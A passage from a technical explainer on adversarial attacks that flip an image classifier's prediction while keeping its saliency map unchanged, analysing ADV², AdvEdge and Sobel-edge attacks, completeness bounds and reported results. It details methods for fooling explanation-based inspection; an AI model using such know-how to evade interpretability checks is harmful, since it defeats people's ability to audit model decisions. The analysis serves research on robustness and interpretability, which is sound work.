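This version has no fixed budget and no projection. The weight $\tau$ (not the constant in the ReLU stand-in) controls how strongly the attack avoids visible distortion. Its maps were much closer to the benign maps than plain StAdv's were, by both map distance and IoU.

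However, the ranking of the explanation methods changed with the warping attack, which MASK resisted better than the other three. In the rerun by Abdukhamidov and colleagues on ResNet-50, the map distance with warping was 0.04 for Grad and 0.14 for CAM, while with pixel changes it was 0.08 for Grad and 0.06 for CAM. An explanation method that resists one kind of joint attack may be easy to fool with another.

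## Why the classifier and its explanation can be fooled at the same time

A map-preserving attack seems to have conflicting aims, because it must change the prediction without changing the map that should explain it. In the simplest kind of classifier there is no conflict at all. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness $a$ and $b$, and the classifier computes the score

$$z = 2a - b$$

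Consider a linear classifier that scores a two-pixel image $(x_1, x_2)$ as $z = 2x_1 - x_2$ and predicts one class if $z$ is negative and the other if $z$ is positive. The benign image $(0.2, 0.5)$ has a score of $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$. An attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.05 per pixel brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. The new image $(0.25, 0.45)$ has a score of $0.5 - 0.45 = 0.05$, so the predicted class flips. The gradient of $z$ is $(2, -1)$ at every point, so a Grad map, which shows only magnitudes, is $(2, 1)$ both before and after the attack.

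The prediction depends on the value of $z$, while the Grad map shows only how steeply $z$ changes with each pixel. A different explanation of the same classifier would have changed under the attack. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) notes that in a linear model, multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives that pixel's true contribution to the score. These contributions add up to $z$, so at least one must change when $z$ does. They are 0.4 and −0.5 for the benign image, and 0.5 and −0.45 for the altered one.

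In a deep network, the gradient map changes with the image, so an attacker who alters the image must also keep the map close to the original. Experiments are needed to determine how freely an attacker can do this.

### Choosing the class and the map at random

Zhang and colleagues conjectured that a classifier and its explanation method are partly independent, because the saliency map describes only part of what determines the prediction. They call this the "prediction-interpretation gap". If they are right, an attacker should be able to choose a class and an unrelated map.

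One experiment tested this on ResNet-50 with ADV², the joint attack that adds a saliency-map term to the prediction loss. For each image, the targets were a random wrong class and a map set to 1 inside a random patch and 0 everywhere else. The patch was a rectangle or a circle, at a random angle and position.

| Explanation method | Attack success rate | Distance to the target map | Distance to the benign map |
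|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 100% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| CAM | 100% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| MASK | 99% | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| RTS | 100% | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Aiming for an arbitrary map barely weakened the attack on the classifier, and the average probability of the wrong class was at least 0.95. For three of the methods, the maps also moved much closer to the target. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the benign map and the target was at least the difference between the last two columns. The attack reduced this distance from at least 0.46 to 0.04 for CAM, from at least 0.42 to 0.07 for RTS, and from at least 0.27 to 0.15 for MASK.

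The Grad result is much weaker. The same calculation guarantees only that the starting distance was at least 0.06, which is less than the final distance of 0.10, so these averages don't show that the attack brought the Grad map any closer to its target. A blank map would also score fairly well, since its distance to the target is the patch's share of the image, or 0.10 if the patch covered a tenth of it. Zhang and colleagues do find the Grad maps visually similar to the patches in their sample images, but the averages alone wouldn't establish that similarity.

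In a second test, the attacker tried to reproduce the saliency map of a benign photograph from another class, which was never the class the classifier was meant to predict after the attack. This is a more natural target than a solid patch because the explanation method has produced such a map before. For example, the classifier might label a cat as a truck while the map shows the outline of a dog from another photograph. The attack changed the prediction every time for all four methods, with an average probability of at least 0.99, and the resulting maps closely resembled the target maps.

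*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) shows that an attacker can also steer the maps for CLIP, a newer kind of model that matches images with text, toward a chosen target without changing its predictions.

CAM and Grad may differ partly because a CAM map has far fewer values for the attacker to control. Piland and colleagues point out that a DenseNet's CAM map, before enlargement, is a 7 by 7 grid, or 49 values. The grid in ResNet-50 is the same size. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the attacker can adjust about 3,000 numbers for each value in the CAM map. A Grad map has 50,176 values, so the attacker can adjust only three numbers for each. This is only a rough guide, because the perturbation budget limits every adjustment and each pixel affects many map values at once.

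### What each method leaves out

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gap between a classifier and its explanation exists because each explanation method captures only one aspect of the classifier's behaviour. Grad uses only gradients. MASK measures how the prediction changes when part of the image is removed, but does not use the network's internal layers. CAM uses the internal layers but does not measure how the prediction changes. RTS gets its features from a separate encoder, which may not behave like the classifier. An attacker therefore only has to make the altered image resemble the benign one in one respect.

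If so, an image built to fool one method should still produce a suspicious map under another. This mostly happened. Images built against Grad had CAM maps 0.24 away from the benign ones, about the same as the 0.22 for plain PGD images. Images built against MASK had RTS maps 0.74 away, compared with 0.22 for PGD. But images built against CAM had maps closer to the benign ones than PGD images did under both RTS (0.13 against 0.22) and MASK (0.18 against 0.28), so the methods seem to share some information.

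### Integrated gradients and completeness

Zhang and colleagues analysed integrated gradients to explain why Grad was the hardest method to imitate. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to fix a fault in plain gradients. It illustrates the fault with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map attributes none of the output to $x$.

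Integrated gradients compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually a black one, and gives pixel $i$ the score

$$m[i] = (x[i] - \bar{x}[i]) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x[i]}\, dt$$

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image. In the example, the baseline is 0, the average gradient is one half, and $x$ changes by 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

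This accounting always balances. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i m[i] = f(x) - f(\bar{x})$$

This property is called completeness, and according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives the size and sign of the attribution scores their meaning. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that raw gradients lack it. In the two-pixel classifier, the gradient entries add up to $2 - 1 = 1$ whatever the classifier's score is.

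Zhang and colleagues used completeness to argue that a joint attack faces a real conflict. They take a classifier with two classes, where $f(x)$ is the probability of the class the attacker wants, and write $x_\circ$ for the benign image and $x_*$ for the altered one. They then compute integrated gradients for the altered image, with the benign image in place of the black one. If $\delta = x_* - x_\circ$ is the attacker's change, pixel $i$ gets the score

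$$\Delta m[i] = \delta[i] \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_\circ + t\,\delta)}{\partial x[i]}\, dt$$

By completeness these scores add up to the change in the prediction, and a sum can't exceed the sum of the magnitudes:

$$f(x_*) - f(x_\circ) = \sum_i \Delta m[i] \;\le\; \sum_i \big|\Delta m[i]\big|$$

Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore require scores with a total magnitude of at least 0.8. Zhang and colleagues treat this total as the change in the map and conclude that a confident wrong prediction requires a large change.

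The mathematics is correct, but $\Delta m$ is a single map computed with the benign image as a "surrogate baseline", not the difference between two maps that anyone would look at. The choice of baseline matters. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(a, b) = ab$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With a black baseline, $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each input one half. With $(1, 0)$ as the baseline, it gives everything to the second input. Suppose that $(1, 0)$ is the benign image and $(1, 1)$ the altered one, a far larger change than a real attack would make. With the black baseline, the map changes from $(0, 0)$ to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, while the surrogate calculation gives the change as $(0, 1)$.

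The total is 1 in both calculations, and this is no accident. If the two images share any baseline $\bar{x}$, the baseline cancels:

$$\sum_i \big(m_*[i] - m_\circ[i]\big) = \big(f(x_*) - f(\bar{x})\big) - \big(f(x_\circ) - f(\bar{x})\big) = f(x_*) - f(x_\circ)$$

So the bound also holds for ordinary maps $m_\circ$ and $m_*$, without the surrogate, as long as both maps explain the same class, keep their positive and negative signs, and have not been rescaled.

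Sundararajan and colleagues compute the saliency map for the highest-scoring class, as is normal, and a successful attack changes which class that is. An inspector who compares the maps from before and after the attack is therefore usually comparing maps for different classes. Completeness requires each map to add up to the difference between its class's score for the image and for a baseline, such as a black image. Suppose the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.99 before the attack and the wrong class 0.99 afterwards, and gives both almost zero for a black image. Each map then adds up to about 0.99, so completeness allows the two maps to be identical.

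Even where the bound applies, it may allow a change in the map that is too small to notice. A probability can change by at most 1, which is about 0.00002 per pixel when spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 map. Whether this is visible depends on the size of the map's scores. For example, if the positive scores sum to 10.5 and the negative scores to −9.5, the total is 1, and a change of 1 is only a twentieth of their combined magnitude. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too loose to prevent an attack.

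The proof doesn't support their extension of the argument to other gradient-based methods, including Grad. The two-pixel classifier is a counterexample. If a sigmoid turns $z$ into a probability, the attack raises that probability from 0.475 to 0.512, a change of about 0.037, while the Grad map of the probability changes by a total of only 0.0014. Grad may still be hard to imitate in deep networks, but completeness can't be the reason.

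The inequality also holds in only one direction. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) point out that large changes in the scores can cancel in the sum. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly labels a windflower before and after an attack on its integrated-gradients map, although the two maps share only 0.1% of their 1,000 most salient pixels.

For a linear classifier, however, the pixels' contributions to the change in $z$ do not cancel under the worst attack. The attacker pushes every pixel in the direction that helps, so the contributions all have the same sign. In the two-pixel example they are 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to the full change of 0.15. As an explanation, these contributions account for the whole attack, although the same classifier's Grad map does not show it at all. Chen and colleagues prove that, for one-layer models with the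 benign image as the baseline, penalising the total magnitude of these contributions during training is the same as training for robust predictions.

### Comparing the maps of two classes

An attack that changes a classifier's label from "monkey" to "fish" can weaken the evidence for "monkey", strengthen the evidence for "fish", or both. Comparing saliency maps for only one class can miss one of these changes. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares the maps for both classes before and after the attack.

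Write $I(x, c)$ for the map of class $c$ on image $x$, and suppose that its values add up to the class score $S_c(x)$. Let $y$ be the true class and $y'$ the wrong one. A map can't change by less than its total does, so

$$\|I(x_*, y') - I(x_\circ, y')\|_1 \ge S_{y'}(x_*) - S_{y'}(x_\circ)$$

$$\|I(x_*, y) - I(x_\circ, y)\|_1 \ge S_y(x_\circ) - S_y(x_*)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the scores by image gives

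$$\text{total change} \;\ge\; \big[S_y(x_\circ) - S_{y'}(x_\circ)\big] + \big[S_{y'}(x_*) - S_y(x_*)\big]$$

The second bracket is the wrong class's lead on the altered image, which can't be negative if the attack has succeeded. Dropping it leaves

$$\text{total change} \;\ge\; S_y(x_\circ) - S_{y'}(x_\circ)$$

The right-hand side is the clean margin, which is the true class's lead on the benign image. The size of the perturbation doesn't appear, so allowing a larger perturbation can't remove the requirement.

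Suppose the benign image scores 8 for "monkey" and 3 for "fish". The two maps must then change by at least 5 in total. The attacker could bring both scores to 5.5, which requires a change of at least 2.5 in each map. Or the attacker could leave "monkey" at 8 and raise "fish" to just above 8. The monkey map could then stay the same, while the fish map would have to change by at least 5.

In the second route, an inspector would see a monkey map that adds up to 8 before the attack and a fish map that adds up to about 8 after it, and the two maps could look the same. The attack changes the fish map, but an ordinary inspection misses this because nobody would have displayed the fish map for the benign image.

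The derivation agrees with the published proposition except for a factor of one half. Boopathy and colleagues average the two changes instead of adding them, so their bound for this example is 2.5. One line of their proof subtracts the map for the wrong image-class pair, but this is a misprint, and the lines before and after it have the correct term. Their assumption is also stronger than necessary. A map may differ from the class score by a constant, such as the score of a baseline image, because the constant cancels when the same class appears on both sides.

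The bound is more informative for CAM than for integrated gradients, because a CAM grid has few values. A change of 5 spread over 49 values is about 0.10 per value, which would raise the fish map's average from 0.06 to 0.16. But the bound is weak whenever the two classes start with similar scores. If two dog breeds have scores of 8 and 7.9, the maps need to change by only 0.1 in total, and an attacker who will accept any wrong class can choose one with a similar score.

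In Boopathy and colleagues' measurements on small networks, the median change in the maps was also only about a fifth larger than the median bound, the minimum change. The change was 9.82 and the bound 8.11 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 4.36 and 3.54 for CIFAR-10.

They then built joint attacks that kept the map change as small as possible. For CAM on a reduced version of ImageNet, the change was 62.0 with the two-class measure and 49.3 with the true class alone, in units of the benign map's range. Raising the budget to 60% above the minimum for a successful PGD attack altered the two-class figure by about 2% and the one-class figure by about 6%. This supports the two-class measure less strongly than one might expect, because the one-class change was also large and nearly constant. With budgets this close to the minimum, even a single map was hard to preserve.

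Piland and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about single-class maps by another argument. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave every probability the same, but under completeness, the total of every map would rise by 100. Subtracting the fish map from the monkey map instead gives a map that adds up to the margin between the two classes. That total is 5 for the benign image and zero or less after a successful attack.

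### Why the guarantee disappears on the screen

Both bounds apply to a map's raw values, but a displayed map has usually been processed in several steps. The procedure in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* takes absolute values, sums the colour channels, caps scores at the 99th percentile and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. Without the cap, a few extreme pixels can leave the map almost entirely black, according to *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the procedure.

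Taking absolute values discards the signs. A map of $(0.6, -0.1)$ adds up to 0.5 and a map of $(-0.6, 0.1)$ adds up to −0.5, but both appear as $(0.6, 0.1)$. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) also uses a display that keeps the signs by showing positive and negative scores in different colours.

Rescaling a saliency map discards its total. Suppose the fish map of the benign image has four values, $(1.5, 1, 0.5, 0)$, which add up to 3. The attack multiplies each value by $8/3$, which raises the total to 8. The map has changed by 5, as the bound requires. But if the software divides each map by its own largest value, the fish maps from before and after the attack both become $(1, 0.67, 0.33, 0)$. The monkey map hasn't changed, so even an inspector with all four maps would see no difference.

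Boopathy and colleagues prove a more general version of their bound, in which a map's total may be any fixed increasing function of the class score. That version doesn't help here, because the divisor changes from one map to the next. Dividing both maps by the same number preserves the comparison, and their own experiments do this using the range of the benign map. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) similarly recommends, for ordinary use, a single scale for a whole set of maps, based on their joint 99th percentile. Without a shared scale, the strongest point of every map gets the same shade, even if the underlying values differ drastically.

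Several common methods never had the guarantee in the first place:

| Explanation method | What the map's values add up to | Does the two-class bound apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Grad | Nothing tied to the class score | No |
| CAM, before rescaling | The class score, apart from a constant | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Only the positive part, since it sets negative values to zero | No |
| Integrated gradients, with signs | The class score minus the baseline's score | Yes |
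| MASK and RTS | Roughly the size of the marked region | No |

For CAM and integrated gradients, the comparison still requires having the benign image and knowing both classes, which someone inspecting a single suspicious image doesn't. Someone training a classifier has the benign image and its true class, but doesn't know which wrong class a future attacker will choose. Boopathy and colleagues therefore weight the map changes for all the wrong classes by their predicted probabilities, and use the result, which approximates the two-class measure, as a training penalty.

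## Placing the perturbation on the edges of the image

ADV² may change every pixel of an image, including those in a clear sky or on a blank wall, where noise is easiest to see. *AdvEdge* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2021) proposed two versions of the attack, AdvEdge and AdvEdge+, that put the noise on edges, where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Abdukhamidov and colleagues extended the tests in 2022, in the paper that also contains the rerun of ADV². The journal version, *Hardening Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023), added more networks and datasets.

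They give two reasons for perturbing edges. Neural networks are usually sensitive to edges, so changes there help to fool them, and people are less likely to notice a change at an edge than one in a smooth area.

### Measuring an edge

The Sobel filter finds edges by comparing the brightness on opposite sides of a pixel. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, use it in an attack of their own. Number the brightness values around a pixel row by row, with the pixel itself in the centre:

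$$\begin{bmatrix} b_1 & b_2 & b_3 \\ b_4 & b_5 & b_6 \\ b_7 & b_8 & b_9 \end{bmatrix}$$

The filter compares the row above the pixel with the row below, and the column on its left with the column on its right. The values directly next to the pixel count double:

$$G_x = (b_1 + 2b_2 + b_3) - (b_7 + 2b_8 + b_9), \qquad G_y = (b_1 + 2b_4 + b_7) - (b_3 + 2b_6 + b_9)$$

For each comparison, the software lays a 3 by 3 grid of multipliers over the pixel and its neighbours and adds up the nine products. The strength of the edge combines the two results:

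$$S = \sqrt{G_x^2 + G_y^2}$$

Suppose a dark area meets a bright one just to the right of the central pixel:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix}$$

The row above adds $0.2 + 2(0.2) + 0.8 = 1.4$ and the row below subtracts the same amount, so $G_x = 0$. The left column adds $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ and the right column subtracts $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$, so $G_y = -2.4$. The edge strength is 2.4. In a uniform patch, the terms cancel and the strength is 0.

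These raw numbers can exceed 1. A straight edge between black and white has a strength of 4, and the maximum is about 4.5. An attacker who wants weights between 0 and 1 has to rescale them, for example by dividing by 4, which turns 2.4 into 0.6.

### The two masks

AdvEdge keeps the combined loss of ADV², written here as $\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}$, and multiplies each step by the edge weight:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x_\circ)}\Big(x^{(i)} - E(x_\circ) \otimes \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(x^{(i)})\big)\Big)$$

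Here $E(x_\circ)$ holds the edge weights of the benign image, and $\otimes$ multiplies pixel by pixel. With the usual step size of 1/255, a pixel with a weight of 0.6 changes by 0.6/255 at each step.

AdvEdge+ replaces every weight above 0.1 with 1 and every other weight with 0. The attack then applies full steps to pixels on an edge and leaves all other pixels at their original values.

None of the three papers states how the attack scales the Sobel numbers. The journal version repeats the equations for the mask unchanged. The scale matters a good deal for AdvEdge+, as a few patches show:

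| Brightness of the left, middle and right columns | Raw Sobel strength | Divided by 4 | AdvEdge+ with raw weights | AdvEdge+ with divided weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.60 | Full steps | Full steps |
| 0.50, 0.53, 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.06 | Full steps | No change |
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.02 | No change | No change |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | No change | No change |

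With the divided weights, a pixel passes the threshold if the brightness on its two sides differs by more than about 25 of the 255 levels. With the raw weights, a difference of 7 levels is enough, so the attack may change a much larger part of the image.

The weights might be raw, because Abdukhamidov and colleagues write that AdvEdge "amplifies the noise on the edges". Amplifying a step requires a weight above 1, while a weight between 0 and 1 would shrink it. But the wording may be loose, and a reader who wants to be sure would have to check the code that the group published with the journal version.

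### The highlighted region is missing from the mask

All three papers describe the noise as falling on the edges inside the region that the saliency map highlights. If a dog stands in front of a fence and the map highlights the dog, the noise should follow the dog's outline but not the fence's.

The printed equations don't do this. $E(x_\circ)$ depends only on brightness, and a fence has strong edges too. The saliency map affects the update only through the loss, and the sign function discards the size of the loss's gradient. Suppose the gradient is 0.5 at a pixel on the dog's ear and 0.0005 at a pixel on the fence. If the two pixels have the same edge weight, the attack changes them by the same amount.

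The highlighted region could still have some influence on where the noise builds up over many steps. The steps add up at pixels where the gradient keeps its sign and cancel where the sign keeps flipping. The sign may well flip more often at a fence pixel that hardly affects either loss than at a pixel on the dog. But this would be a weak and indirect form of targeting, and the group did not measure what share of the noise lands inside the highlighted region.

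An attacker who wanted the behaviour in the description would need a second factor in the mask:

$$E(x_\circ) \otimes R(x_\circ) \otimes \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}\big)$$

where $R(x_\circ)$ is 1 inside the highlighted region and 0 outside it.

An earlier project did use a mask with an explicit saliency term, though for a different purpose. Linardos, Little and McGuinness (2019), in *MediaEval 2019*, wanted to hide holiday-style photographs from scene-recognition software without spoiling the pictures. They multiplied a single signed gradient step by a mask that combined a blurred Sobel map with a prediction of where people would look, so their saliency map described human attention rather than the classifier. The mask removed the noise from flat areas and from the areas most likely to attract the eye.

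Restricting the perturbation to the edges weakened their attack. On photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, accuracy fell to 73.5% with a step size of 0.05. Their second method, which changed every pixel with the same step size, reduced accuracy to 45.8%.

### How faint an edge can still get the full budget

The AdvEdge experiments used 300 steps of 1/255 and a perturbation budget of 0.031. If every step at a pixel goes in the same direction, a pixel with edge weight $w$ can change by at most

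$$\min\Big(\varepsilon,\; 300 \times \frac{w}{255}\Big) = \min(0.031,\; 1.18\,w)$$

The second term reaches 0.031 at a weight of about 0.026, so any pixel with a larger weight can use the whole budget, as it could under ADV². This takes 8 steps for a pixel with a weight of 1, 80 steps for a weight of 0.1, and 264 steps for a weight of 0.03. Even the faintest slope in the table of patches, with a divided weight of 0.02, can change by 0.024, or six brightness levels.

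So AdvEdge's weights mostly slow the growth of the noise. A divided weight of 0.026 corresponds to a difference of about 7 brightness levels across a pixel, which the textures of fur, grass or gravel easily exceed. With raw weights, a difference of 2 levels would be enough.

The calculation assumes the extreme case, in which all the steps at a pixel go in the same direction. If the direction were random at each step, 300 steps would typically change the pixel only about as much as 17 steps in the same direction (roughly the square root of 300). At a weight of 0.1, that is a change of 0.007, less than two brightness levels, while unweighted steps would often reach the budget limit. The weighting therefore does reduce the noise at pixels where the attack has no consistent direction. Most pixels presumably lie between these extremes.

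AdvEdge+ never changes a pixel with a weight of 0.05, whereas under AdvEdge that pixel could reach the full budget in 159 steps. Pixels that the threshold excludes cannot contribute to the wrong prediction, so in principle the stricter mask makes that prediction harder to produce.

The two earlier papers give 1/255 as the step size of the attack, but the journal version is slightly less clear. There, Abdukhamidov and colleagues give 1/255 as the step for updating the estimated map in the equation for attacking MASK, and they mention an optimiser that adjusts the learning rate as the attack runs. With a larger step, edges fainter than 0.026 could also get the full budget.

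Putting the edge weight into the budget would make the restriction real. Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, had already done this for attacks on the classifier alone. They require the change at each pixel $p$ to satisfy

$$\|\delta_p\|_2 \le a\,w_p$$

where $w_p$ is a Sobel weight between 0 and 1 and $a$ is the largest change allowed at a full-strength edge. They measure $\delta_p$ in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances match the differences that people perceive. Under this constraint a pixel with a weight of 0.1 may change a tenth as much as a pixel with a weight of 1, however many steps the search takes. The same rule with AdvEdge's budget would limit it to 0.0031, less than one brightness level.

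In a test on 100 ImageNet photographs and the classifier Inception-v3, the colour-based attack without edge weights succeeded every time. With edge weights it succeeded on 91% of the photographs, both when any wrong class would do and when the target was always "coffee mug". Only 3% of the photographs resisted both attempts. The edge weights also concentrated the changes. For a photograph of a submarine, they cut the total change from about 1,595 to 987, but the Euclidean size, which gives more weight to large changes, fell only from 3.83 to 3.77. The attack left the sky almost clean and added more noise to the water.

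That loss of nine points suggests how much a strict edge limit lowers the attack's success rate. The result isn't directly comparable with AdvEdge, because Bassett and colleagues allowed only 5 or 10 steps and a longer search might have succeeded more often.

### Why edges are a plausible place to attack

Many saliency maps look like drawings of the edges in a picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) drew attention to this. According to Subramanya and colleagues' summary of that paper, some saliency methods depend on neither the model nor the process that generated the data. This is a serious flaw in an explanation, since an edge detector does not use the classifier at all. Warnecke and Rieck show that LRP maps for several photographs overlap strongly with the output of a Sobel filter, although the LRP maps are more nuanced.

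This is a reason to place the noise on edges in a map-preserving attack. If the map is already bright there, any extra sensitivity the noise creates should stand out less than it would in an empty part of the map.

The argument fits Grad best, because Grad scores individual pixels and can follow a thin line. CAM's 7 by 7 grid is too coarse to trace an outline, so the argument fits it badly. RTS and MASK favour compact regions, whose interiors may contain few edges.

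Warnecke and Rieck tested directly whether edges are a good place to fool a classifier. They note that under certain conditions a saliency map equals the gradient that white-box attackers use. If edges resemble saliency maps, an edge map might stand in for the gradient, and someone could attack a classifier without knowing anything about it. Their simplest attack adds or subtracts a multiple of the Sobel output:

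$$\delta = \pm\,\mu\, S(x)$$

Subtracting worked slightly better. They tested the attack on 5,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, with VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 as the classifiers, and counted any change of label as a success. For comparison, they subtracted random noise of the same overall strength. The noise did better than the edges on VGG-13, equally well on ResNet-50 and slightly worse on Inception-v3.

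This is weak evidence that edges are especially vulnerable. Warnecke and Rieck point out that the noise changes every pixel while the edge attack changes only a small fraction of them, so the comparison is a little unfair to the edge attack. But if edges were especially vulnerable, one would expect the edge attack to have a clearer advantage.

Their second attack kept the form of the filter and trained its numbers. The optimiser looked for a small grid $k$ that raises the classifier's loss as much as possible when the attacker adds the filtered image to the original:

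$$\min_k\; -\sum_{x} \ell\big(x + x * k,\; f(x)\big) + \lambda \|k\|_2^2$$

The symbol $*$ means sliding the grid over the image, and the last term keeps the numbers in the grid small. On VGG-13, the success rate was 27% with the Sobel filter and 56% with a filter trained on only 100 images. With 1,000 training images, success roughly doubled on ResNet-50 and tripled on Inception-v3. Filters trained for one network also worked on the others.

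The trained filters are the better evidence for a link with edges. The objective does not require the filters to detect edges, but one of the 3 by 3 filters for ResNet-50 has −1.00 in the centre, about 0.80 on each of the four sides and about −0.53 in each corner.

The nine numbers add up to only 0.10, so the filter returns almost nothing where brightness is constant and responds mainly to contrast. It closely resembles the Laplacian of Gaussian, another classic edge filter. The attack can give many images the same wrong label. With a larger 5 by 5 filter and faint perturbations, 39% of the successful attacks on ResNet-50 made it predict "window screen", perhaps because the filter adds a fine mesh to the picture.

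These attacks are much cruder than AdvEdge. The success rates above come from perturbations with a typical size of a tenth of the full brightness range, more than three times the largest change AdvEdge's budget allows. The attacks also target only the classifier, since Warnecke and Rieck take inspiration from saliency maps but never try to control one.

Earlier evidence comes from attacks on a neural network that draws outlines. Cosgrove and Yuille (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, perturbed photographs so that this network would mark edges everywhere. With a budget of 16 brightness levels, the same photographs also lowered the accuracy of image classifiers not used in the attack, from 71% to 16% for VGG-16 and from 76% to 37% for ResNet-50. Much of the effect on VGG-16 is unsurprising, since the outline network started from a copy of VGG-16, but ResNet-50 has a different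 design. When Cosgrove and Yuille shuffled the pixels of the perturbation, ResNet-50's accuracy was still 71%, so most of the drop depended on the perturbation's spatial pattern.

False edges can thus badly degrade a classifier's performance. But an attack that draws edges everywhere puts many of them in smooth areas, which AdvEdge+ does not perturb. The experiment is therefore better evidence that classifiers are sensitive to edges than that noise should be confined to an image's existing edges.

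### Success rates and map distances

The 2022 tests used the same 1,000 photographs as the rerun of ADV², with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 and the usual four explanation methods. Under PGD, the attack success rate was 1.00 for ADV², AdvEdge and AdvEdge+ in all eight combinations of classifier and explanation method. The edge masks clearly don't prevent the attack, but the success rate can't be used to rank the three attacks because it was the same for all of them.

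The target class's probability also differs little between the three attacks. With MASK on ResNet-50, it was 0.54 for ADV², 0.60 for AdvEdge and 0.53 for AdvEdge+. With MASK on DenseNet-169, it was 0.59 for ADV² and 0.63 for both AdvEdge and AdvEdge+. With the other three explanation methods, the attacks were within about 0.02 of one another.

The map distances are more informative:

| Network and explanation method | ADV² | AdvEdge | AdvEdge+ |
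|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad | 0.081 | 0.077 | 0.074 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| ResNet-50, MASK | 0.545 | 0.529 | 0.482 |
| ResNet-50, RTS | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| DenseNet-169, Grad | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| DenseNet-169, CAM | 0.093 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| DenseNet-169, MASK | 0.546 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| DenseNet-169, RTS | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.109 |

AdvEdge+ has the lowest distance, or ties for it, in every row. For CAM and RTS the gain is only 0.001, which could easily be chance, since the table gives no margin of error. For Grad the distance falls by 7% to 9%, a small effect that fits the idea that edges matter most for maps that can follow them. The largest gain is for MASK on ResNet-50, where the distance falls by 12%, from 0.55 to 0.48, but the attacked maps are still so far from the benign ones that the difference would hardly matter to an inspector.

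Abdukhamidov and colleagues conclude that their attacks outperform ADV² at imitating the benign map. The differences favor their attacks, but most are too small to support this conclusion.

They also report higher IoU scores than ADV² for both attacks and call the improvement significant for Grad, CAM and MASK, but don't describe a statistical test. AdvEdge+ had the best scores overall in the 2021 tests, though AdvEdge scored higher for RTS on DenseNet-169. The papers don't give the cut-off above which a pixel counts as highlighted, and the choice of cut-off can change the IoU a lot. With a very low cut-off, nearly all of both maps would count as highlighted, and the IoU would be close to 1 for almost any attack.

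The 2021 paper reports 100% success on 10,000 images, which is the entire dataset, but it also states that the test included only correctly classified images. Both networks misclassify about 22% of ImageNet's photographs, so the two statements can't both be right.

The journal version adds tests on VGG-16 and Inception-v3 and on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The success rate under PGD stayed at 100% in every test. The target class's probability, averaged over the ImageNet tests, was 0.671 for ADV², 0.684 for AdvEdge and 0.680 for AdvEdge+. The added networks and datasets make the results more general, but the differences between the attacks are just as small as before.

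### Less visible noise, by a measure that favours edges

Stealth is the main selling point of the edge masks. The group measures it with structural similarity (SSIM), a standard score for comparing a damaged image with the original, and defines the noise rate as 1 − SSIM. For a small window of the benign image $x$ and the same window of the attacked image $\hat{x}$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_2)}$$

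Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ is the covariance of the two versions. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero.

By this measure AdvEdge and AdvEdge+ needed much less noise than ADV² under PGD. The difference was largest for MASK, where AdvEdge+ had the least noise of all.

SSIM, however, treats the same noise very differently in flat and busy areas. Suppose the attack adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 and doesn't change the average brightness. If the noise is unrelated to the picture, the formula reduces to

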